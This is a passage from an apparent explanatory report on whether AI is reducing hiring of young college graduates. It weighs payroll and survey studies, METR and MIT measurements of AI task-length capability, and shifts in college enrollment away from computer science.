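One result points more directly to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, on whether people give Claude a task to complete or use it to help with their own work. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand over the task. A one-standard-deviation increase in that kind of use was associated with a fall of about 10 percent at ages 22 to 25 and about 4 percent at ages 26 to 30, with little change among people over 40. There was no such pattern for use that helps people with their own work. It's hard to see why high interest rates would hurt young workers most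 in the occupations where people hand tasks over to Claude.

Government records point in the same direction. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Lee Tucker, covers workers aged 22 to 24 and sorts industries, not occupations, by exposure to AI. Their employment in the most exposed fifth of industries fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer people. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because employment had shrunk. For example, a firm with 100 juniors that hires 30 a year has a hiring rate of 30 percent. If it shrinks to 88 juniors and hires 26 a year, the rate is about the same, but the next class finds four fewer openings.

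### Firms that adopted AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) measures firms' use of AI more directly than exposure scores do. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm has advertised a job whose main purpose is to build generative AI into the firm's work. By March 2025, about 10,400 of the 281,000 American firms in the data had done so. These were mostly large firms, and together they had around 16 percent of the jobs in the data.

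Hosseini and Lichtinger then used LinkedIn profiles to track junior and senior staff at both kinds of firm. Junior employment moved in parallel in both groups from 2015 to 2022. It began to fall at the adopters in early 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9 percent lower relative to other firms. Senior employment at the adopters kept growing as before. The result held when they compared juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, which removes the effect of anything that affected the whole firm, such as a bad year for sales.

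The adopters hired fewer juniors, and the juniors they already had became less likely to leave. Tasks that AI can do also disappeared from advertisements for junior posts more than from those for senior ones. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) found something similar in 9.4 million advertisements from across the economy. From late 2023, employers advertised fewer of the jobs that AI could do most of, which accounts for 52 percent of the fall in advertised jobs' average exposure to AI. Changes to the tasks within similar jobs account for another 39 percent. Graduates therefore face fewer openings in some fields and different duties in the jobs that remain.

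Firms that advertise for AI specialists aren't a random sample, so something else about them might explain the fall. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested one possibility, that these firms cut junior staff more when interest rates rise, and found no sign of it. Their method also misses firms whose staff use chatbots but that don't advertise for AI specialists, which probably makes the estimate too small. Graduates whom the adopters turned away may have found work at other firms, so a 9 percent gap between firms doesn't mean the country has 9 percent fewer junior jobs.

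Other studies of adoption disagree. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, cite research linking the use of Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to more hiring of entry-level software engineers. The best-known results on this side are from Denmark, where the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys about chatbot use to government records. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, report that by the second round of this work, almost everyone in workplaces that supported chatbots was using them, but there was no measurable effect on earnings. Early-career employment did decline in Denmark, according to *How Much Labour Displacement* (2026), but workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI didn't account for most of the decline.

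The decline among Danish juniors was no larger in the workplaces where people used AI most, which is strong evidence against the idea that chatbots simply replaced juniors wherever they were adopted. It is weaker evidence about graduates who were never hired, because the earnings results describe people who have jobs. The results also may not apply to firms that hire specialists to rebuild the work around AI, which is a bigger step than encouraging staff to use a chatbot. A firm may also stop recruiting because it expects AI to do the work later, regardless of what its staff use now.

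### Half the effect, or a local one

Brynjolfsson and colleagues examine two weaknesses in their payroll evidence. The first is that education may explain part of the result. In the sample they trust most, young employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When they compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the difference halves to 9 points and is only marginally significant.

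One reading is that something besides AI has been hurting college-level jobs, such as the damage the pandemic did to students' education. The other is that AI hurts these jobs because it is best at the written-down knowledge that colleges teach, so removing the effect of education also removes part of AI's effect. They can't tell from the data which is right, so they treat the two figures as the ends of a range. They also found the gap in occupations that employ few graduates, which counts against education as the whole explanation.

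The second weakness is that national surveys show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey, and the true figure in that survey could be zero. The ADP firms are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations, and graduates may have moved to employers that ADP doesn't cover.

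The two sources closely agree on white-collar industries: in professional, information and financial services, the gap is 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. They differ on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young employment growing faster in the exposed occupations. Changes to the survey's population weights in 2024 explain some of that difference. The ADP figures are therefore a better guide for graduates going into consulting or banking than for those going to work in schools or hospitals.

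### What had already gone wrong by November 2022

The strongest objection to blaming AI is timing. Frank and colleagues used monthly unemployment insurance claims to estimate how likely workers in each group of occupations were to be claiming benefits. Workers in occupations exposed to AI usually face much lower risk than others. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and the exposed workers' risk leveled off in the quarters after its release. If AI had been driving the change, their risk should have kept rising as more firms adopted it.

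These claims are weak evidence about new graduates, who often can't get unemployment insurance because they haven't worked long enough. Most come from people who have lost a job, and the payroll studies find fewer jobs starting, not more ending, so claims can hold steady while junior hiring falls.

Frank and colleagues' second test is harder to dismiss because it follows graduating classes directly. Using more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles, they found that the classes of 2021 and later entered AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and that the gap opened before late 2022. Harvard's David Deming told OPB that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release, which suggests to him that something else caused it. Employ America, a research group, adds that only 3.7 percent of American firms reported using AI in September 2023.

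Brynjolfsson and colleagues also see the early decline but interpret it differently. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones during the pandemic, when office work continued and much other work stopped. By November 2022 this relative employment was back at its 2018–19 level, and it then fell about another 17 points. A return to normal would have ended in late 2022, but this decline went on for more than three years.

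That accounts for the direction after 2022, but not for the class of 2021's difficulty in getting exposed jobs. It also doesn't show that AI had an effect straight away. *How Much Labour Displacement* reports that when the Stanford economists allowed for shocks to individual firms in a follow-up, the decline became statistically visible only in 2024. The class of 2023 may therefore have graduated mostly into the end of a hiring boom, and later classes into a market that AI was starting to change.

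Earlier slumps also show that a gap like this one doesn't need AI. Meng and Chen used the same government records as Tucker and measured how much worse exposed industries did for the young than for the old:

R = (log Eˣ − log Eᴺ) for ages 22–24 − (log Eˣ − log Eᴺ) for ages 35–44

Here Eˣ is employment in exposed industries and Eᴺ is employment in all others. From 2022 to the end of 2025, log Eˣ fell by 0.143 for young workers and log Eᴺ rose by 0.082. For the older group, log Eˣ rose by 0.023 and log Eᴺ by an implied 0.070 or so. R therefore changed by −0.225 − (−0.047) = −0.178, a relative loss of about 16 percent for young workers in exposed industries. For the same industries, R changed by −0.168 around the 2001 recession and by −0.193 around the 2008–09 recession.

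Young people in office industries seem to do badly whenever hiring is weak. In the recent period, though, employment of older workers in the exposed industries held steady, whereas in both recessions they lost jobs too. Meng and Chen caution that the estimates for older workers are imprecise. In a separate national survey, the recent gap shrinks from −0.127 to −0.020 when they weight every small group of workers equally.

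### Interest rates and remote work

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and expensive borrowing tends to make firms cautious about hiring. Frank and colleagues found that the shrinking advantage of AI-exposed occupations closely followed the Fed's rate. ChatGPT's release appears to have had a large effect if their model leaves out the interest rate, but once they include it, exposure to AI after the release adds almost nothing to the model.

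Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tried to remove the effect of interest rates, by comparing occupations that are equally sensitive to them, and the 18-point fall didn't change. Their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it could miss an effect on office work. Tucker's estimate falls between the two. It finds that monetary policy explains up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment through mid-2025.

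Interest rates may explain much of why the job market turned in 2022, but they are a weaker explanation for why it kept getting worse for the young alone. The payroll gap kept widening through June 2026, even though borrowing costs stabilized and then fell after rates peaked.

Remote work may have hurt newcomers in particular. Beginners learn by having someone nearby to correct them, so a firm whose staff work from home may prefer people who already know the job. In *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) compared occupations that people can do from home, such as software engineering, with others, such as mechanical engineering. Young graduates' unemployment rose by almost one percentage point between 2017–19 and 2022–24 in the occupations that can be done from home. In the others, the difference between young and older workers returned to normal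 soon after 2020. They estimate that remote work explains 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment.

They also studied a large company that hired fewer beginners when its offices closed. When the offices reopened, it went back to hiring them, except on teams spread over several places. AI can't explain that difference, since both kinds of team worked for the same firm at the same time.

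The 64 percent is a share of a fairly small rise in unemployment among graduates under 29, from an average of 3.1 percent in 2017–19 to 3.7 percent in 2022–25, so remote work would account for about 0.4 of a percentage point. The calculation also assumes that remote work caused everything that went wrong in jobs people can do from home, and those are often the jobs most exposed to AI. When the researchers held AI exposure constant, the pattern remained. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues held remote work constant instead, 15 of the 18 points of the payroll gap remained. The gap also appears among bank tellers, filing clerks and receptionists, who can't easily work from home.

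Remote work and AI could both be causes, and they may reinforce each other. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that moved to remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. Work that people already do through shared documents and messages is probably easier to hand over to AI.

### The summer of 2026

If AI is shutting graduates out, unemployment should jump when a new class enters the job market. Fairlie and Wu looked for this jump in the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026. They studied non-students aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree was a bachelor's. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared summer 2026 only with earlier summers.

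They found the usual seasonal pattern and no spike. They then added the "sidelined unemployed", people who wanted a job but hadn't searched in the past four weeks. Including them made the rate nearly two points higher, but it still showed no significant increase in 2026. When they compared occupations, they found a sign of trouble in those that people can do remotely.

This result weighs against a sudden collapse but is compatible with a slower decline. The comparison years are 2022 to 2025, and several of those summers were already poor for graduates. The payroll records imply a net loss of about two jobs for every hundred young workers over three and a half years. A loss that gradual would be hard to see in a survey with small samples of young people in particular occupations.

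The studies also count the same person differently. Suppose a student graduated in 2025 expecting to become a programmer and found no opening. The table shows how each measure would record what she did next.

| What she does next | Payroll gap | Official unemployment | Fairlie and Wu's wider measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manages a shop | Widens, perhaps twice | No change | No change |
| Keeps applying | Widens | Rises | Rises |
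| Stops applying but wants a job | Widens | No change | Rises |
| Starts a master's degree | Widens | No change | No change |

All four outcomes widen the payroll gap, but only one raises official unemployment. Someone who thinks the shop job is a real loss will give more weight to the payroll studies, and someone who mainly fears joblessness will give more weight to the surveys. The shop job matters a good deal for scarring, because a lower-paying first employer or occupation is one of the main ways a bad start has lasting effects.

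### Results by class and by subject

Most of these studies follow age groups rather than graduating classes. The members of a group aged 22 to 25 change each year, so a fall in its employment shows that recent classes are doing worse than earlier ones did at that age, but not what happens to each class later. As the class of 2023 passes 25, any lasting loss should appear in the payroll data for the next age group.

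The evidence so far is only suggestive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that among 26-to-30-year-olds, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 5 to 7 points relative to the least exposed, depending on which firms they include. Only the larger figure is statistically clear. Most people in that age group in mid-2026 had started work before ChatGPT was released.

The LinkedIn data do follow classes, but only up to the class of 2024, with job starts through December of that year. Graduates who went into exposed jobs used to find them faster than their classmates found other jobs, but that advantage shrank after 2022. Frank and colleagues leave out anyone with no recorded job within three years, so the graduates who struggled most are missing.

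They also used millions of university syllabuses to see who had studied material that overlaps with what language models can do. After ChatGPT's release, those graduates had shorter job searches, and those who got jobs highly exposed to AI started on higher pay. This is a useful warning against telling students to avoid every subject that AI is good at. But the syllabuses go up to 2017, the salaries are a model's estimates, and higher starting pay for people who got these jobs doesn't help those who didn't.

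Survey results broken down by subject look worse. The Economist used ten years of data that American universities collect from new alumni. Between 2022 and 2024, the share in full-time work fell by only 1.5 percentage points among graduates in the fifth of subjects least exposed to AI, such as education, philosophy and civil engineering. Graduates in the most exposed fifth, which includes computer science, did much worse. The technology hiring boom also ended in those years, so the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from an ordinary industry slump like the one Swedish computing graduates met after 2000.

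How well computer science graduates seem to be doing depends on the measure. They now have some of the highest unemployment rates of any subject, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung*. Yet The Philadelphia Inquirer reported an analysis by Burning Glass, a labor-market research organization, in which computing graduates through the class of 2025 were doing worse than before but still better than most others. Both could be right if computing graduates hold out longer for a good job instead of taking whatever is available. The Economic Innovation Group compared the jobs young computing graduates held in 2023 and 2024 with the jobs such graduates held before the pandemic, and saw little sign that they were leaving the field.

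*Graduating Into Disruption*, by Cody Orr, Lee Tucker and Lawrence Warren (2026), is designed to separate these possibilities. It scores each subject by the average AI exposure of the jobs its graduates took before language models spread. If 60 percent of a subject's graduates went into jobs with an exposure of 0.8 and 40 percent into jobs with an exposure of 0.3, the subject would score 0.6. The score can't reflect anything students did in response to AI, because it uses only earlier graduates.

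The study then tracks employment and earnings at fixed intervals after graduation, and how long graduates take to find a first job. It also separates subjects that lead to a few exposed occupations from subjects whose graduates have less exposed alternatives. That would test whether narrow degrees are the risky ones, as the Swedish crash suggested. The summary of the June 2026 draft describes this method but gives no results, so it is still largely unknown which classes and subjects have lost most, and for how long.

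### What the gap might cost

The recession research gives a rough way to convert the present gap into a lifetime loss. Each percentage point of unemployment costs college graduates roughly $4,700 in 2019 prices, or 1 percent of earnings, over ten years.

| Size of the shock | Points | Loss over ten years | Share of ten years' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent graduates' rate minus all workers' rate, June 2026 | 1.6 | About $7,500 | 1.6% |
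| Rise in recent graduates' rate, March 2019 to March 2026 | 2.0 | About $9,400 | 2.0% |
| Severe recession | 5.0 | About $23,600 | 5.0% |

On the first line, the average graduate loses about eight weeks' pay over the ten years. If the overall unemployment rate was still near 4.1 percent when the rate for graduates fell to 5.2 percent, the loss drops to around $5,000.

These figures may well be too high. The recession estimates use the overall unemployment rate, and young people's unemployment usually rises more than the overall rate in a recession. An extra 1.6 points of unemployment among recent graduates alone is therefore a smaller shock than a recession that raises the overall rate by 1.6 points. The standard equation would use the overall rate of about 4 percent and count 2026 as a good year to graduate, which shows how poorly it fits a market where few people lose jobs and few get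 them.

Pay is another reason for caution. In past recessions, low wages were a better sign of lasting damage than low employment, and the payroll records show little difference in young people's starting salaries between exposed and less exposed occupations. But those records leave out bonuses and shares, and they can't show the drop in pay for someone who left the exposed occupations.

The figures could also be much too low for the graduates who were hurt most. The figures are averages, and the largest losses probably fell on graduates seeking work in a few occupations. An average across all subjects would have hidden the much larger early losses of the Swedish computing graduates who entered the job market during the technology crash.

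The recession estimates also assume that hiring recovers. For a 1.6-point shock, the yearly losses start at about 2.9 percent of pay and then shrink. Over a decade, they add up to roughly 17 percent of one year's pay before discounting. If the junior jobs never came back and the losses stayed at 2.9 percent, the total would be 29 percent, and graduates who entered later would lose just as much.

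## Does AI capability arrive in jumps or steadily, and does hiring follow at the same pace?

AI's success rate on most written office work has risen steadily, by eight to ten percentage points a year. AI has improved faster on programming tasks that a computer can check, where a single release can look like a jump. Hiring has not closely followed either pace. In the year to June 2026, AI became able to finish programming tasks several times longer than before, but the gap in young workers' employment widened no faster than it had previously.

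The shape of progress also decides how much warning students get, since changing course takes them years.

### Waves and tides

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), an MIT study, tests two accounts of AI progress. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at a narrow set of tasks. In a rising tide, it improves somewhat at almost everything at once.

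To tell them apart, the researchers looked at how AI's success depends on the length of a task, meaning the time an experienced person would need for it:

Pr(success) = Λ(α + β log₁₀T)

T is the length of the task in minutes, and Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The slope, β, measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is a large negative number, AI can do nearly all short tasks and almost no long ones, with only a narrow band in between. A better model moves the curve to the right, and tasks in that band go from failure to success. If β is close to zero, the same shift raises the success rate on every task a little.

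In an invented example, the length of task that AI completes half the time rises from one hour to 100 hours. The table shows what happens to a ten-hour task.

| Slope (β) | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 98% |
| −1.08 | 25% | 75% |
| −0.27 | 43% | 57% |

The first slope is made up to show a clear wave. The middle one comes from the MIT researchers' reanalysis of data from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a study of mostly programming tasks by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The last is the MIT result.

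For their own data, Mertens and colleagues took tasks from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people in each occupation do. They kept those on which a language model could plausibly save at least a tenth of the time, and had GPT-5 write realistic examples of each. Then 41 models answered the examples, and people with at least six months' experience in the occupation scored the answers from 1 to 9 without knowing that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the work without edits. The July 2026 version covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 scores.

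Managers would have accepted 60 percent of the answers. The fitted curve is Λ(1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀T), so for a one-hour task:

Λ(1.02 − 0.27 × 1.78) = Λ(0.54) = 63 percent

For a ten-hour task it gives a success rate of 57 percent. With the steeper slope from the programming data, the rate would have dropped from 63 to 37 percent.

Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, which fits a broad, gradual rise in capability. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from about 60 to 70 percent. Task length did not affect success much more than average in any group of occupations, and it made no clear difference in about half of them.

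The test leaves out some of what makes work hard, because each task came with all the information needed to do it and answers were limited to 700 words. Workers' estimates of how long a task takes are also imprecise, which would make the curve look flatter than it is. The researchers calculate that the estimates would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from the programming data.

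The study also includes no models released after August 2025, so it can't show whether later ones brought a wave. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88 to 97 percent on most of these tasks by 2030. They call this an upper bound because computing costs may slow progress. More recent evidence from METR points the other way, at least for programming.

### How long a task AI can finish

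METR's main measure is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff time skilled people on over a hundred tasks, run each model on the same tasks, and fit a logistic curve like the one above. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark them.

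| METR published | Model | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a work week |

Faisal (2026) gives the last figure in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* and adds that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

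The estimate rose from five hours for Opus 4.5 to twelve for Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months later, but the size of this apparent jump is uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that the 95 percent confidence interval for the later model runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had too few long tasks for a more precise estimate, and METR has since added much longer ones.

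METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimate of any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low.

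A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete doesn't always reflect the same gain in ability. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and a model that makes the first move will seem to jump in ability even if it has improved only a little.

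Progress also seems to have sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on an eleven-week study of internal data at Anthropic. It estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

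Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other ways of analyzing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

On programming, some AI releases probably bring a noticeable step in capability on top of a fast trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted the Anthropic scores and found that they fit a jump when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR's staff had argued against a jump with no change in slope. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers.

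### Why the two findings don't conflict

The MIT and METR results agree better on speed than they seem to. Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task AI could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's doubling time. Over a year, that makes tasks about 22 times longer. What this does to any particular task depends on the slope. Take one that AI gets right 60 percent of the time:

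- With the MIT slope, success rises to 68 percent after a year.
- With the slope from the programming data, it rises to 86 percent.

For someone whose job consists of that task, the first means a year of gradual change, while the second may end the job.

The type of task explains the difference in slope better than the field of work does. In the MIT data, computing and mathematical occupations have a slope of −0.29, almost the same as the average. METR's original tasks have a clear goal and a result that a computer can check, whereas the MIT tasks are open-ended and a person has to judge the answer.

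Companies can train AI to do checkable work by letting it practice and rewarding each success. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that this is much harder where success is vague or slow to appear. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added some tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful.

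AI performance also varies greatly by type of task inside AI companies. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmarks with the companies' own records. He estimates that if the benchmark trend carried over to ordinary work, the best models should have had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability by September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate of about 12 minutes for its internal work. The gap fell to 33 times when he compared the same models. Naam lists the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, but the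 low figure fits the MIT study, in which AI never reached 80 percent on tasks longer than about five minutes.

AI may be able to do the work of new software developers sooner than that of their senior colleagues. METR describes its two-hour tasks as those that someone with little background knowledge, such as a new hire or a freelancer, could do in two hours. Beginners are more likely to get small, self-contained jobs with a test that shows whether the result works, while experienced programmers spend much of the day on problems that depend on knowing the project and the people involved.

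### Why hiring can move in steps

None of this measures how much employers use AI. In a workplace, someone has to give the AI the right information, connect it to the firm's systems and check the results, and small firms may find this costs more than it saves. Few American firms reported using AI in the first year after ChatGPT came out.

Paid use has grown quickly since then. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026). Revenue also rises when existing customers use AI more, so the number of firms using it has probably grown much more slowly.

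Hiring can still change suddenly when use spreads gradually. One reason is that AI has to be reliable enough to be worth using. Suppose a firm pays a junior analyst $60 to write a routine report. Having AI draft it and a senior colleague check it costs $20, and a bad draft costs another $100 of the senior's time. The expected cost of using AI, if it succeeds with probability p, is:

cost = 20 + 100 × (1 − p)

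At a success rate of 55 percent, the cost is $65 and the firm keeps using juniors. A year later, at 64 percent, the cost is $56 and the firm has no reason to hire juniors for this work. A nine-point improvement in AI's success rate took the firm's demand for juniors on these reports from full to zero.

At another firm, fixing a bad draft costs $200, so AI is cheaper only once it succeeds more than 80 percent of the time. That would take almost two more years at the same pace. If firms' costs differ this much, each one may stop hiring abruptly while hiring across the industry falls slowly.

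In the MIT data, AI's success rate falls from 67 percent on six-minute tasks to 44 percent on five-day tasks. At a gain of eight to ten points a year, AI would reach 67 percent on the five-day tasks within two to three years. If employers all required the same success rate, AI would reach it on most of this work within two or three graduating classes.

Many employers will want more than a good first draft. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on real tasks at Epoch AI, a research organization. None of them, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A firm that wanted to replace a junior completely would have had no reason to act yet, but one that wanted to hand over half of a junior's tasks might have had a reason.

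A second reason is that large employers often decide once a year how many graduates to take. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold between one decision and the next, so steady progress looks like a jump to whoever sets the budget.

Firms can also cut hiring because of what they expect AI to do. A new graduate usually costs more than she produces at first and makes up the difference over several years, so an employer deciding in 2026 has to guess what AI will be doing in 2029. Some chief executives have radically changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). METR's chart, however, doesn't measure how many jobs AI can replace.

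Expectations can shift faster than the technology does. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, she thought this was much too low. If the same news changes many managers' expectations, they could freeze hiring at the same time, even if AI would become worth using in their firms at different times.

### Looking for a break

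If sudden gains in AI reduced junior hiring, that hiring should drop soon after an important release, and drop most in software. The decline at firms that adopted AI fits this pattern most closely. It began in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. Other studies date the start of the decline anywhere from 2021 to 2024.

The pace of change in junior hiring doesn't match the pace of AI progress either. The shortfall of young workers in the payroll records grew by about six points a year up to June 2025, and by four points in the year after that. Between August 2025 and February 2026, METR's time horizon rose from about two hours to about twelve. If junior hiring had followed the programming benchmarks, the shortfall should have grown much faster than before.

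The payroll figure covers all exposed occupations, so it could hide a sharper fall among programmers, for whom the evidence is mixed. The effect of the newest models may also appear late, because employers that recruit a year ahead had chosen many of their 2026 graduates before Opus 4.6 came out.

Timing alone will probably never show whether hiring responds to jumps in AI capability, because new models come out so often. METR added new models to its page on 15 dates between March 2025 and May 2026, about one a month, so a drop in hiring in any month will fall close to some release. Economists also can't compare cities, as they did for dial telephones, because employers everywhere can buy a new model on the day it comes out. A more promising test would compare junior programmers, whose work a computer can often check, with juniors in jobs equally exposed to AI where only a person can judge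 the result.

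## When would the loss fall on a few classes rather than on all who come later?

The loss would fall on a few classes if AI cut junior hiring suddenly and students and employers then adapted within a few years. If AI cut hiring a little more each year, or if they couldn't adapt, the loss would spread across every later class. American students are now leaving computer science quickly, but they aren't clearly moving away from AI-exposed work in general. Changing subject wouldn't help much if employers stopped training beginners.

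### Ten classes and four kinds of shock

In the invented example below, ten classes graduate a year apart. The table shows how many percentage points unemployment is above normal when each class graduates. Each point costs a class 1 percent of its earnings over ten years, roughly what it has cost American college graduates in past recessions. In the two columns with adjustment, students and employers take four years to adapt fully to a change, about the length of a degree.

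| Class | Recession | Sudden jump, with adjustment | Sudden jump, no adjustment | Steady rise, with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 to 10, each | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 20 | 50 | 17 |
| Share borne by the three worst-hit classes | 92% | 75% | 30% | 35% |

In the recession, hiring recovers without anyone having to change what they are doing, so the classes that graduate when hiring is near its lowest bear almost all of the loss.

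After a sudden jump in AI, the first four classes each lose 5 percent, and the fifth, which chose its subjects after the jump, loses nothing. The total loss is two thirds larger than in the recession, because the fourth class does as badly as the first.

If nobody can adapt, all ten classes lose 5 percent. The three worst-hit classes then bear 30 percent of the total, the same as their share of the ten. The total of 50 is probably too low, because the cost per point is based on the assumption that hiring recovers.

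In the last column, AI reduces junior hiring by another half point every year. Each class's loss is:

Lₜ = Aₜ − Aₜ₋₄

Here Aₜ is the total reduction by year t, and Aₜ₋₄ is the part that people have had time to adapt to. For the tenth class, the loss is 5 − 3 = 2 percent. No class loses more than that, so the harm would be hard to spot, but it continues with each new class. By the twelfth class, the total loss across classes would be larger than after the sudden jump with adjustment.

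In the equation, a class's loss depends on how much has changed in the four years before it graduates, so adapting to earlier changes may not be enough to protect later classes. If AI reduced hiring by one point a year, every class from the fourth onward would lose 4 percent. If a new five-point jump came every four years, every class would lose 5 percent, as if nobody had adapted. Losses stay with a few classes only if a quieter period follows the burst, but AI progress seems to be speeding up.

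### Students are leaving computer science

The lag may be longer than four years, because students first have to notice that something has changed. *You're (not) Hired* found that junior hiring in exposed industries fell immediately after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Gioino (2026) points out in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up* that students didn't start abandoning computer science in visible numbers until about three years later.

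Enrollment has fallen steeply since then. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026), based on records from colleges with 97 percent of American students, shows enrollment in computer and information science at four-year colleges down 8.4 percent in a year. The center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) puts the drop at 12.4 percent for the autumn. Two-year colleges had a similar drop, and graduate enrollment fell by 10.4 percent. Health subjects at four-year colleges grew by 6.2 percent.

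These totals include students in every year of a degree, so the number of new students has probably fallen faster. If a program has four equal-sized classes and only the newest one shrinks, a 12.4 percent drop in the total means the new class is about half the size of the one it replaced. Some older students have probably switched subjects too, which would make the drop among new students smaller than that.

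Goldman Sachs economists led by Pierfrancesco Mei looked for the same pattern across more than 180 subjects, scoring each by how likely AI is to automate the jobs its recent graduates hold. Before the 2024–25 academic year, they found no statistically significant link between that risk and changes in enrollment. In 2025–26, computer science and computer programming each shrank by more than 10 percent, while healthcare and engineering grew by about 3 percent, according to *College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Mei wrote that students have usually taken a few years to respond, because they wait to see how earlier graduates do and can't easily reverse their early choices. He thinks they may be moving faster this time.

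The wider shift is much smaller. *20 College Majors Most Exposed To AI Job Disruption* (Durden, 2026), which reproduces much of the Goldman note, gives an average fall of a little over 1 percent in subjects that lead to high-risk jobs with weak growth. That average includes the two computing subjects, so most of the others can't have fallen much.

### Are students leaving exposed subjects in general?

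Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, concluded that students are not turning away from the degrees most exposed to AI. Enrollment in those degrees was 8 percent higher in 2025 than in 2017, because growth in subjects such as engineering more than made up for the fall in computer science. Between 2024 and 2025, enrollment tended to do worse in more exposed subjects, but the link was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

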